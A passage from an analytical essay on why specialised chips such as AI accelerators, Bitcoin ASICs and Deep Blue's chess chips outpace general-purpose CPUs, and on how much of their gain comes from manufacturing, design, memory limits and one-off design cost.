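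Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as a gain. But these are theoretical peak speeds, and real programs may gain less.

Recent growth in the speed of ordinary PCs looks much weaker. PassMark, a company that collects test results from PC owners, found that the average desktop CPU tested in 2024 was 9.5% faster than the year before, and the average laptop CPU 13.9% faster. According to TechSpot (2025), the desktop average then fell by 0.5% and the laptop average by 3.4% in the first two months of 2025, the first decline since PassMark began collecting results in 2004. Temsamani (2025), in *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years*,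 points out that the fastest desktop chip in PassMark's tests hadn't changed for three years, but advises against reading much into data from part of a year.

PassMark's averages depend on what people buy as well as on what engineers can build. Tom's Guide's *New benchmark shows CPUs are getting slower for the first time* (2025) reports several explanations from PassMark, including cheaper hardware, low-power PCs and differences between versions of Windows. None of these would mean that new CPU designs had become worse.

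| What the figure measures | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU, all cores, SPEC benchmark | 2004–2013 | 29% |
| One CPU core, PassMark benchmark | 2008–2023 | about 9% |
| Whole CPU, PassMark benchmark | the decade or so to 2023 | about 32% |
| GPU, 64-bit arithmetic | 2006–2023 | about 40% |
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | about 49% |
| Average desktop CPU tested by PC owners | 2024 | 9.5% |

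Official statistics don't settle the comparison between CPUs and GPUs. Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish (2024), in *Direct Volume Measures for Semiconductors*, explain that price indexes for CPUs use detailed data, while those for GPUs, TPUs and custom chips rely on average prices across very broad categories. Some of the apparent difference between CPUs and the other chips may therefore come from how statisticians measure them.

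### The fast lane and the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth predict that users with enough demand and suitable calculations will move to specialised chips and keep getting large improvements, while everyone else will stay on CPUs that improve more and more slowly.

Some users will be left with slowly improving general-purpose chips because their work gains little from custom hardware. A bank's database, for example, can't process all withdrawals in parallel, because two people might each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125. Other groups are too small to pay for a custom chip, and Thompson and Spanuth give climate modellers as an example. A third group might have enough total demand but no way to organise thousands of small buyers. Cloud companies can help this group by paying for a chip and renting it out, as Google does with its TPUs.

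Thompson and Spanuth also worry that specialised chips will reduce the incentive to develop a successor to today's silicon processors. Users whose software works only on specialised chips would have to rewrite it before they could switch, which would shrink the market for the new technology.

The prediction about the fast lane has held up well for AI. Performance per dollar for AI hardware grew as quickly in 2023–2025 as it did for CPUs in their fastest period of improvement, while the average PC tested in early 2025 was slightly slower than the year before. Supercomputers have also moved toward GPUs. According to Prather, fewer than 10% of the world's top 500 systems used them in 2013, compared with about 30% in November 2023, when those machines provided half of the list's total computing power.

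The claim about a slow lane is harder to confirm. A whole CPU that improves by 32% a year isn't stagnating, provided that programs can use its cores. Small scientific fields have also moved into the fast lane without chips of their own. Prather wrote her black-hole program from scratch to run on GPUs, and says that one GPU can handle simulations that might have needed 10 to 20 CPU-based computers. A chip just for black-hole simulations would never have found enough buyers, but her field could use chips whose development others had already paid for. The field still had to do the work of rewriting its software, as the model would predict.

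The 2021 article also predicted that future chips would be more specialised than GPUs, because a chip now needed fewer buyers to be worthwhile. Five years later, some very specialised chips exist, such as the HC1 from Taalas, which runs a single language model. But according to Epoch AI, most of the money spent on AI chips in 2025 still went to Nvidia's GPUs, even though some custom chips offered more performance per dollar on paper. Epoch AI cautions that its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are closer to what those companies pay to have them made than to what an outside customer would pay.

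### Are GPUs and modern CPUs special-purpose?

Deep learning is Thompson and Spanuth's main example of a move to specialised chips, but it moved first to GPUs, which were already a mass-market product. People who bought GPUs for graphics had paid for their development, and almost every computer had one. Nvidia had also created a programming language, CUDA, that made GPUs easier to use for other work. AI researchers could therefore start without finding any buyers, let alone 83,000. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* calls the GPU "semi-specialized".

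Thompson and Spanuth accept that GPUs serve a broad range of applications, and expect only later chips to be narrower. Their argument still explains why AI work moved off CPUs. But the success of GPUs is weaker evidence for fixed, single-purpose chips, because GPUs have the large market and flexibility that originally helped CPUs win.

The CPU has also become less general. Intel has added AMX, a unit for the matrix calculations used in AI. The Next Platform lists other special circuits that CPU makers have built in for encryption, graphics and signal processing. Phones have gone further. Thompson and Spanuth found in 2018 that general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of an iPhone's main chip.

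They could fairly count this as specialisation too. But it doesn't take money away from CPUs as in their cycle, because anyone who wants the special circuit still buys the CPU that contains it. The circuit also doesn't need its own market, because its maker can spread the design cost over millions of processors.

Foundries also weaken the cycle. A foundry can use income from AI chips to develop new manufacturing processes, then use those processes to make CPUs. Money that moves from CPUs to AI chips can therefore still help improve CPUs, at least for companies that use the same foundry. It helps a CPU maker less if that company depends on its own factories.

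Another objection is that slower progress in manufacturing also holds back custom chips. Flamm finds signs of the slowdown in the prices of memory chips and foundry-made custom designs, as well as in Intel's CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth reply that specialised chips are much less affected, because the latest process is often not the most economical choice for them. That is a good answer for chips that gain a lot from their design and can stay on an old process, but it works less well for the leading AI chips, which use recent processes and have to improve with each generation.

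## How much of the gain comes from fabrication

When a company replaces a custom chip with a faster one, the improvement can come from smaller transistors or from a better design. The constant-ratio argument holds only if custom chips gain as much from each new process node as CPUs do. But if custom chips improve mainly because transistors do, their progress will also slow when manufacturing progress slows, so they can't make up for slow progress in CPUs for long.

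### Hsu's next chess chip

The Deep Blue chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second on a 0.6-micron process. In 1999 Hsu wrote that a new design on a 0.35-micron process could reach about 30 million positions per second, 12 to 15 times as many.

Hsu didn't say how much of this speedup would come from the finer process. If a circuit's speed rises in proportion as its transistors shrink, the finer process makes the chip 0.6/0.35 = 1.7 times as fast, and the new design has to supply the remaining factor of 7 to 9. The old design left room for such a gain, because Hsu hadn't spent much time on speed. He knew the chip could be much faster if it started some calculations before it was certain to need them, but he thought this too risky so close to the 1997 match.

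A 0.35-micron chip also fits (0.6/0.35)² = 2.9 times as many circuits into the same area as a 0.6-micron chip. If it kept them all busy in parallel, it would be 1.7 × 2.9 = 5 times as fast without any improvement in design, and design would account for a factor of only 2.4 to 3. Design therefore contributes a factor of between 2.4 and 9, depending on whether the extra transistors count as a gain from manufacturing.

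Hsu's next projection relied almost entirely on better manufacturing. He expected a single 0.18-micron chip with four chess processors to sustain a higher speed than Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second. Moving from 0.35 to 0.18 micron makes room for 3.8 times as many circuits, roughly enough for four processors, and nearly doubles their speed under the same assumption. Four processors searching 58 million positions per second each would reach about 230 million. Hsu never built either chip, but by his projections the new design would have brought a large gain once, and later chips would have improved as fast as the transistors did.

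### How CPUs compare

Researchers can split CPU progress in a similar way by estimating how fast an old processor would be on a newer node. They increase its clock frequency in proportion to the speed of a simple logic gate, and enlarge its cache so that it spends the same share of time waiting for memory. Any further improvement in real processors comes from architecture (how designers organise the circuits) or software.

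From Intel's 386 in 1985 to about 2012, manufacturing and architecture contributed almost equally to the speed gains of commercial processors. Architecture and software together made processors about 100 times as fast. Better compilers alone made one program in a standard test suite 18 times as fast on the same hardware.

But the architectural gains needed transistors too. The number of transistors on a processor grew about 16,000-fold over 25 years, and designers used them for larger caches and for circuits that run several instructions at once. According to Pollack's rule, an engineering rule of thumb, the performance of a CPU core grows with the square root of its number of transistors, so doubling the transistors makes a core about 1.4 times as fast. In the years when each node also made transistors about 1.4 times as fast, a core's speed roughly doubled per node.

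A dedicated chip that fills the extra space with copies of the same circuit would gain a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 from the same node, so its lead over a single CPU core would grow by about 40% per node. It would also lose more than the CPU core if transistor counts stopped growing. CPUs with many cores can also use their extra transistors for parallel work, so the lead over a whole CPU should grow more slowly.

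### Measuring the gain that transistors don't explain

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tried to separate the two sources of improvement in four kinds of accelerator. They call the part that doesn't come from transistors the chip specialization return, or CSR:

CSR = (reported gain) / (gain expected from the chip's physical properties).

The gain is measured relative to an older chip, in either speed or work done per joule. Suppose that a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one and has four times as many transistors, each twice as fast. Its physical gain is 4 × 2 = 8, so its CSR is 12/8 = 1.5. The designers have made the chip 1.5 times as fast as better transistors alone would have made it.

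Fuchs and Wentzlaff took the reported gains from published test results. They estimated the physical gains with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model calculates how many transistors can be active at once and how fast they are, based on the chip's node, area or transistor count, clock frequency and power limit.

Power limits greatly reduce the gain for large chips. In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres could do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nanometres. If the large chip is limited to 800 watts, its advantage drops to about 300 times, because it can't run all its transistors.

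CSR includes gains from better algorithms and compilers as well as better circuits. It is a strict measure, since a chip that uses twice as many transistors to run twice as fast shows no improvement in CSR. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that a larger and more complex chip needs new architectures and programming methods just to keep its CSR constant.

### Video decoders, GPUs and neural networks

The first case was video decoding, which turns compressed video back into pictures. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 12 custom decoder chips presented between 2006 and 2017. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels per second as the 2006 chip, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many per joule. But the fastest also had about 36 times as many transistors and was made on a 40-nanometre process, compared with 180 nanometres for the 2006 chip. Its CSR was below one, so it used its transistors less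 effectively than the 2006 chip.

GPUs did only slightly better at drawing computer games. Between 2011 and 2017, frame rates in five tests based on three popular games rose four- to sixfold, while CSR ended at 0.95 to 1.44 times its starting value. Over the longer period from 65-nanometre to 16-nanometre GPUs, performance rose 13- to 16-fold, while CSR rose at most 1.6-fold.

The first GPU architectures on a new node usually had a lower CSR than the last ones on the old node, and later architectures improved on them. Some of the design work in each generation therefore only recovered the CSR lost in the move to the new node.

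Neural networks on FPGAs gave a different result. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared designs spanning about four years for two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. The fastest design was 24 times as fast as the slowest for AlexNet and 9 times as fast for VGG-16. All the FPGAs were made on just two nodes, 28 and 20 nanometres, and CSR rose up to sixfold for both networks. One team used the Winograd transform, which reduces the computation needed for small image filters.

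Even here, the fastest designs were fast because they used more of the FPGA's circuits, and they did not have the best CSR. VGG-16 was also harder to speed up than AlexNet because it needs about 20 times as many operations per image and demands more of the chip.

In a blog post for SIGARCH, a group for computer architecture researchers, Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the difference to the age of each field. Researchers had studied video decoding for three decades, and recent chips used much the same building blocks. Deep learning was newer, and engineers were still finding better methods. In the paper, they expect deep learning's CSR to level off too as the field matures.

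### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining shows most clearly how a fixed task can run out of design improvements. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earn a reward. To win, a miner applies a fixed function, SHA-256, to slightly different versions of the block until one result meets a target. The attempts are independent, so a chip can make as many in parallel as it has circuits for.

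Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs, and soon after to ASICs. To compare chips of very different sizes, Fuchs and Wentzlaff counted attempts per second per square millimetre. By this measure, the best ASICs were about 600,000 times as fast as an AMD Athlon 64 CPU and almost 600 times as fast as the first ASICs, so the first ASICs must already have been about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU.

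Of the later 600-fold improvement, a factor of about 300 (roughly eight doublings) came from better transistors and only a factor of about two (one doubling) from better design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also give slightly different figures for ASICs from late 2012 to 2016, with a 510-fold total gain, of which transistors contributed 307-fold. Chip specialization return (CSR) did not improve in the last two years of that period.

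ASICBoost, one of the few new ideas, rearranged the calculation to make mining about 20% more efficient. A miner can get this gain only once. Most other chips simply made more attempts in parallel.

The manufacturing gain was also unusually large because mining chips started on old processes. They went from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months, much faster than Moore's law, and CSR for energy efficiency fell sharply during the move. Makers could pay for a newer node sooner than they could design a better circuit. Once they caught up with the newest node, their chips could improve only as fast as the foundries did.

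This history fits the constant-ratio argument well. The first ASICs gained a huge lead from specialisation, and almost all later gains came from new nodes, which also improve CPUs. If transistors stopped improving, the lead would remain, but both kinds of chip would stop getting faster. Switching to custom chips can therefore produce a very large jump in performance on a fixed task without starting a new trend of rapid growth.

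### Why a fixed task runs out of improvements

Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe three ways to specialise a chip and illustrate each with Google's first TPU. Designers can simplify circuits, as Google did by using 8-bit whole numbers. They can split the work among many parallel circuits, such as the TPU's grid of multipliers. They can also add circuits for particular steps, such as the TPU's circuit for applying a neural network's activation function (a simple formula that adjusts each result before it goes to the next layer).

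Each method has a limit for a given calculation. Parallel circuits help only until there is one for every step that can run at the same time. After that, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the running time.

Special circuits can shorten such a chain by combining several steps into one. At the extreme, the chip would store the answers to all possible inputs in a table and look them up. But each extra bit of input doubles the size of the table. A 32-bit input requires about 4 billion entries, and a 64-bit input about 18 billion billion.

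Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated accelerators for 16 common calculations, from encryption to sorting, on nodes from 45 to 5 nanometres. Most of the speedup came from splitting the work among parallel circuits, and most of the energy savings came from better transistors. Both gains depend on manufacturing, because more parallel circuits need more transistors.

### Where the wall would be

To estimate how much improvement was left, Fuchs and Wentzlaff plotted the best results in each field against the chips' physical capability. They fitted a straight line and a flatter, logarithmic curve, then extended both to 5 nanometres, which the industry's roadmap at the time treated as the last node. They call the resulting limit the accelerator wall.

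| Type of chip | Speed gain so far | Part not due to transistors (CSR) | Further speed gain by 5 nm | Further energy-efficiency gain by 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest | 3 to 130-fold | 1.2 to 14-fold |
| GPUs, game graphics | 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7-fold |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9 to 24-fold | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4-fold | 2.7 to 3.5-fold |
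| Bitcoin ASICs | about 600-fold | about 2 | 2 to 20-fold | 1.4 to 5-fold |

The straight line generally fits the speed data better and the flatter curve fits the energy data better, so the higher estimates for speed and the lower ones for energy efficiency are more plausible. By those estimates, Bitcoin chips could still have become up to 20 times as fast, but only 1.4 times as energy-efficient. Efficiency matters more to miners because electricity is their main cost.

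Some of the ranges are too wide to be much use as forecasts. The estimate for video decoders varies by a factor of more than 40, depending on the choice of curve. It also assumes a chip that uses 7 watts, ten times the highest power measured in any of the real decoders.

Foundries now make chips at 3 nanometres, so 5 nanometres wasn't the last node either. This pushes back the expected limit on the progress of dedicated chips, but there is still reason to expect one, because a dedicated chip for a mature task still gets most of its improvement from better transistors.

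### Nvidia's split for AI chips

AI chips seem to contradict this. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported that single GPUs had become a thousand times faster at running neural networks in ten years. He credited a factor of about 16 to less precise numbers, about 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, and only about 2.5 to the move from 28 to 5 nanometre fabrication. These multiply to 500. The remaining factor of two probably comes from sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero), which his chart also shows.

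In Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Dally contrasts this with a generation ago, when engineers could largely rely on chips getting smaller and faster. Nvidia has an interest in crediting its own engineers, but the main problem with the comparison is that the 2.5 figure is incomplete.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a transistor at 5 nanometres takes up 22% of the area it does at 12 nanometres. That step alone makes room for 4.5 times as many transistors in the same area, which is more than Dally's factor for the whole period. An instruction that multiplies entire matrices needs many multipliers, and Dally seems to count most of their transistors as a design gain, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method would count them as a manufacturing gain.

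Lowering precision is a real design gain, but it can't continue indefinitely, because a number needs at least one bit. Dally's figures are consistent with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's view that design improves quickly in a young field, but they don't show that design will keep improving quickly.

### What newer nodes add to AI chips

*Defying Moore* also argues for older manufacturing technology. It estimates that typical AI workloads would run at most 2.9 times as fast if a chip moved from 12 to 3 nanometres, although the traditional reading of Moore's law suggests an eightfold gain over three generations.

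The reason is memory. The model divides a program's running time into work limited by calculation, work limited by the rate at which memory delivers data (its bandwidth), and work limited by delays. If r is the share of time for each kind of work and s is its speed-up, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (r_memory/s_memory + r_calculation/s_calculation + r_delay/s_delay).

For large language models, the article assumes that calculation takes 64% of the time, memory 26% and delays 10%. A 3-nanometre chip has room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, each about 2.2 times as fast, so calculation becomes 14.5 times as fast. Delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6 if their speed-up follows the square root of the extra circuits. The article assumes no gain at all for memory, because a 12-nanometre chip can use the same fast memory as a newer one. The result is

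1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9.

Even if calculation and delays took no time, the program would run only 3.8 times as fast, because it would still have to wait for memory.

The model did reasonably well in a test on two real GPUs. It predicted that Nvidia's A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, and the measured speedup was 2.1 times. For a recommendation system, it predicted a speedup of 1.8 times, but the measured speedup was 1.2 times.

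The limit of 2.9 is uncertain because it depends on how much of the work is calculation. According to the article, a speech-recognition network spent 80% of its time on the V100 on calculation, 15% on memory and 5% on delays, which would give a speed-up of about 4.5 under the same formula. The limit also covers only the gain from a new node with memory unchanged, so a new GPU with faster memory can improve by more.

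A 2.9-fold gain over three nodes means that f, the speed-up per node in the constant-ratio argument, is only about 1.4 for this kind of work. Memory may limit dedicated chips more than CPUs, because a chip that calculates faster spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. It therefore gains less from the next node unless memory also improves.

### A 12-nanometre chip against newer GPUs

*Defying Moore* then examines whether a better design could make up for the older process. It describes two versions of Galileo, a 12-nanometre architecture for neural networks. One has about the same peak speed as the A100, a 7-nanometre GPU, and the other is meant to compete with the H100, a 5-nanometre GPU.

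Galileo consists of many small cores that each work on a row of numbers at once. Each core has a small programmable unit that sends data to the cores that will need it, so they don't have to request it. Galileo also leaves out GPU hardware that neural networks don't need, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Its arithmetic circuits spend less time idle, so it does more work at the same peak speed.

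The first version trained neural networks 2.2 times as fast as the A100 and ran trained ones 2.5 times as fast, on average over a standard set of tests. It would need 498 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 840 for the A100. The larger version trained networks 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and ran trained ones 1.4 times as fast. It was three to four times as energy-efficient, but trained BERT more slowly than the H100.

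Nobody has built either version, so the Galileo results come from a simulation, while the GPU results come from real hardware. This difference tends to favour the simulated chip. The article calls software a significant hurdle for new architectures. Its simulation also covers only one chip, while developers train large models on many chips at once. Deep Blue's chips sustained only a fifth of their combined peak speed once they had to work together.

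The larger version, at 830 square millimetres, is already as big as a single chip can be, yet its peak speed at 16-bit precision is 22% below the H100's. It would be even harder for a 12-nanometre design to match the GPUs that Nvidia has released since.

If the simulation is roughly right, good design can be worth about two process nodes. This supports Thompson and Spanuth's point that specialised chips don't always need the latest process. But a GPU maker could use many of the same ideas at 5 or 3 nanometres and benefit from both the design and the newer process, as Nvidia did when it added Tensor Cores. Galileo's lead would then last only until its rivals changed their designs, and later improvements would again depend heavily on manufacturing and memory.

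The article's result doesn't contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff's. They found that the largest design gains come from switching to a new kind of chip, and Galileo would be such a switch. They also studied older nodes, from a time when each new node brought larger gains, and *Defying Moore* notes that they didn't examine deep learning in much detail.

### When extra transistors need extra silicon

Seven years later, in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) asked what it would take to keep performance growing as it did in the past. They modelled accelerators over the next eight nodes, from 3 nanometres to A1.8 (1.8 ångströms, or 0.18 nanometres).

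As transistors shrink more slowly, a chip has to grow to make room for more circuits. Yu and Wentzlaff estimate that its area would have to increase at least 78-fold by A1.8, and its manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. Both would nearly double with every node. A chip that already fills 830 square millimetres would have to grow to about 65,000 square millimetres, almost the area of a 300-millimetre silicon wafer.

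Stacking layers of circuits would add area without widening the chip, but it would also concentrate heat. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling could remove enough heat for all the circuits to run, but only for a limited number of layers.

The cost per transistor was already falling more slowly before this. *Defying Moore* estimates that it fell by 38% from 12 to 7 nanometres, by 16% from 7 to 5, and by only 4% from 5 to 3.

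The constant-ratio argument can still hold, because CPU makers face the same physics, but keeping up may become more expensive. So far, a company that redesigns a dedicated chip has got many more transistors for a moderate increase in manufacturing cost. If Yu and Wentzlaff are right, it will have to pay almost twice as much per chip at each node to keep improving at the old rate, in addition to the one-off design cost. This would affect parallel accelerators most, because they have relied most on adding circuits.

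Yu and Wentzlaff suggest making accelerators somewhat less specialised. A chip that combines many narrow accelerators needs space for all of them, even when most are idle. One reconfigurable circuit could do several of their jobs and save a lot of area. They also expect owners to keep chips for longer as adoption of new ones slows. Designers of a narrow chip would then have to keep it useful through more changes in algorithms, which is another reason to make it flexible.

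## What a chip costs to design, and how far better tools help

A custom chip keeps its lead only if someone redesigns it, so it matters whether design software can make a redesign cheap enough for a small team. Two chess programmers, Vincent Diepeveen and Robert Hyatt, disagreed about this on the Computer Chess Club forum in April 2001, after another member asked how one new chip could match the whole of Deep Blue.

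Diepeveen had no doubt that it could. Deep Blue's 0.6-micron process was already outdated in 1997, and by 2001 the standard was 0.18 micron. But he doubted that Hsu could get such a chip made. He guessed that a single factory machine for 0.18-micron chips cost about $12 million and that the next generation would cost much more. He wrote that every year it became less likely that anyone could make their own processor, even though new tools had made designing one far simpler.

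Hyatt replied that software called silicon compilers already laid out a chip's gates and the wires between them, but that designers also had to deal with resistance, capacitance and interference between wires, which he called a nightmare at gigahertz frequencies. In Deep Blue's chip, crosstalk, in which a signal on one wire disturbs another, was corrupting the results, and the designers had to work around it.

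Diepeveen was right that access to new processes was getting more expensive, although Hsu wouldn't have had to buy a $12 million machine, because a foundry spreads that cost over all its customers. Every design needs its own masks, the stencils that project each layer's pattern onto the silicon. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that the price of a mask set is rising much faster than that of a wafer, so a company has to sell more chips to benefit from a new process.

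### What the tools do

Engineers first describe the chip's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. A synthesis tool turns this description into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each store a bit or combine a few signals. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, describe this process for a set of test circuits at 90 nanometres. They gave the synthesis tool a deliberately impossible target of 2 GHz so that it would make each circuit as fast as it could.

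Verification checks that the design does what its designers intended. Software simulates the chip and runs the tests, but people still have to decide what to test. Larger designs take longer to simulate and need more tests, although a team can reuse many tests from its previous chip.

Tools have changed layout more than any other stage. They place the cells, build the network that carries the clock signal, and route the wires through several layers of metal. Then they calculate the resistance and capacitance of the wires and check whether every signal arrives in time. Kuon and Rose's timing software also allowed for crosstalk, so within a few years of Hyatt's post, commercial tools could handle at least part of the problem he described.

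New nodes keep bringing new electrical problems, though. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, Isadore Katz of Siemens, which sells design software, says engineers moving to 14 nanometres didn't understand several effects that appear at very low voltages, but they do now. The first companies on a new node solve such problems with large teams and crude tools, and software makers automate the solutions later. A small team can avoid much of this work by staying on an older node.

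The foundry then makes the masks, which cost the same whether the customer orders one wafer or thousands. Design tools also add connections that let test equipment read and set the stored bits in the finished chips. But the tools can't shorten the wait for the factory, and a mistake that gets past verification can require new masks and a second wait.

### Hsu's two chess chips

In 1985, Hsu finished the circuit design and a working simulator for his first chip, the move generator in ChipTest, within a month. He then spent two full months drawing every wire and transistor by hand, which he found "hellish", according to *Grand Challenge in Chip Design*, Case's (2003) review of Hsu's book. Case adds that by 2003 commercial tools would have done the layout automatically.

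The chip for the 1996 Deep Blue took three years, even though tools had improved since the first chip, because it had to evaluate positions and control the search as well as generate moves. The Deep Blue design had about 42 times as many transistors as the first chip and took about 12 times as long, so Hsu's output per month rose about 3.5-fold. The comparison is rough, because the transistor count is for the revised chip of 1997 and includes dozens of small memories.

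Much of the difficulty was in checking the design. In his 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum, Hsu said that simulating the chip in software was 1,000 or maybe a million times slower than running it. Even with simulation, the first chips had several problems when they arrived in September 1995. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the corrected version came in January 1996, a month before the first match against Kasparov.

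The next version took less time to develop. After losing that match, the team redesigned the evaluation function, increasing it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and the new chips were playing test games by early 1997. A team that starts from a working chip can therefore finish a redesign in about a third of the time the original took, even without better tools. This supports the constant-ratio argument. But Campbell and colleagues say that limits on design time, chip area, and manufacturing cost and time made it difficult to build new chips whenever they wanted another feature.

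### Sharing masks or avoiding them

Hsu had his first chip made through MOSIS, a US service that puts designs from several customers on the same wafers so they can share the cost of the masks. He got enough working chips to meet his team's needs for about ten years. They used them to build ChipTest and Deep Thought, and had 21 left over for Deep Thought 2.

Shared runs still exist, but they have become expensive on recent nodes. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) says that at 16 nanometres and below, some services require a chip of at least 2 × 2 millimetres, which costs nearly $100,000. A university group can afford that for an important project, but hardly for every student in a course. A shared run also yields only a small number of chips, so a company that wants a million needs its own masks.

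An FPGA avoids masks. In *The Chess Monster Hydra*, Donninger and Lorenz (2004) list avoiding long chip design cycles as one benefit of using FPGAs. Hsu said in 2005 that he would probably start with a programmable chip if he were building Deep Blue again. He expected it to be at most 10 to 100 times slower than a fully custom chip, and even that would be far faster than simulation.

To measure the drawbacks of this flexibility, Kuon and Rose built the same circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs, both at 90 nanometres, and compared the area, speed and power of the logic.

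| Measure | FPGA compared with ASIC |
|---|---|
| Area, circuits using only programmable logic | 35 times as large (range 17 to 54) |
| Area, circuits also using built-in multipliers and memories | 18 times as large |
| Delay along the slowest path | 3 to 4 times as long |
| Power at the same clock frequency | about 14 times as much |

The FPGA is so much larger because it needs wires and switches for every connection a customer might want. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the parts that do the logic took up only 3.4% of the area. Built-in multipliers and memories narrow the gap because they are ordinary fixed circuits. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using all of them fully could reduce the area gap to less than fivefold.

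If CPUs double in speed every 1.5 years, the three- to fourfold loss in speed equals 2.4 to 3 years of CPU progress. For a task that splits into parallel pieces, the loss in area matters too. An ASIC the size of the FPGA could hold 35 copies of the circuit, each three to four times as fast, so it could do 105 to 140 times as much work, which equals about ten years of CPU progress. An FPGA therefore makes sense for a custom design with a very large lead over CPUs, or for one that has to change often.

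Automated layout saves a small team two months of drawing, but it gives up some of the speed that makes custom hardware attractive. Kuon and Rose made their ASICs with standard tools, and they cite earlier studies in which fully custom designs were three to eight times as fast as such chips. Multiplying this by the speed gap between FPGAs and ASICs gives a factor of 9 to 32 between an FPGA and a fully custom chip, which roughly agrees with Hsu's guess.

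### Estimates of the one-off cost

Most published figures for design cost come from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). In 2018 it estimated that a 5-nanometre chip would cost $542.2 million to design. Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* quotes lower IBS figures of $436.3 million for 5 nanometres and $650 million for 3 nanometres. IBS estimates $725 million for 2 nanometres, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

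Earlier IBS estimates look too high compared with the firm's own later figures. In 2014 it estimated that a 16- or 14-nanometre chip cost about $310 million to design, but by 2018 its figure was $106 million. Its estimate for 28 nanometres fell from about $85 million to $51 million. Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a similar reduction would bring the 5-nanometre figure down to about $280 million. Some of the drop may be real, because designing for a node gets cheaper as engineers and tool makers learn how to use it.

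The main objection is that IBS assumes a large chip from a company that has to develop everything itself. Shilov points out that start-ups usually design something smaller and license whatever they can, while big companies already own many of the circuits and much of the software they need. Semiconductor Engineering says no chip has ever cost what the charts show, because nobody designs one entirely from scratch, but it still considers the figures the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

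Spending by start-ups gives another check. Innovium built its first chip with $150 million of funding. By the time Marvell bought it in 2021, it had designed three generations of chips, the last at 7 nanometres. It had raised $402 million in total and still had $145 million, so its investors had paid about $257 million for all three generations, including the cost of running the company. Sales income may also have covered some of the work.

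Academic estimates can be lower still. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates the one-off cost of a 7-nanometre chip for language models at about $35 million. This covers masks, design software, licensed circuits, packaging, server design and labour. The figure comes from a cost model, because nobody had built the chip.

These differences matter less when the cost is spread over more chips. The table shows each estimate per chip, for production runs of 10,000 and one million.

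| Node | Source of the estimate | One-off cost | Per chip, 10,000 made | Per chip, 1 million made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | IBS, 2018 | $51 million | $5,100 | $51 |
| 16/14 nm | IBS, 2018 | $106 million | $10,600 | $106 |
| 7 nm | *Chiplet Cloud* | $35 million | $3,500 | $35 |
| 7 nm | IBS | $222.3 million | $22,230 | $222 |
| 5 nm | IBS, 2018 | $542.2 million | $54,220 | $542 |
| 3 nm | IBS | $650 million | $65,000 | $650 |
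| 2 nm | IBS | $725 million | $72,500 | $725 |

The choice of design-cost estimate hardly matters for a million chips if each competes with a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but for 10,000 chips it can decide whether the project makes sense. With a design cost of $3,500 per chip, a custom chip could undercut Nvidia's $34,000 flagship GPU of 2022, whereas a design cost of $54,220 per chip would by itself exceed that GPU's price.

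### One designer and 4.5 billion transistors

The best evidence that tools can help a small team is Epiphany-V, a chip with 1,024 processors that Andreas Olofsson of Adapteva designed for TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Olofsson (2016), in *Epiphany-V*, reports that work started in September 2015 and the finished design went to the factory the following summer. He worked 4,100 hours, and a colleague and three contractors added about 1,000. He claims the design cost a hundredth of the usual amount.

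His software turned the Verilog description into a complete layout without manual work. One pass took 18 to 30 hours on a server bought in 2010, and he could have cut that to under eight with better hardware and more software licences. By comparison, Hsu needed two months to lay out a chip with 36,000 transistors.

Olofsson also says a team of 100 US engineers costs more than $50,000 a day, or about $500 each. At that rate, with eight-hour days, the roughly 5,100 hours of work on Epiphany-V would have cost about $320,000. This estimate leaves out software, licensed circuits and manufacturing, which probably made up most of the remaining cost.

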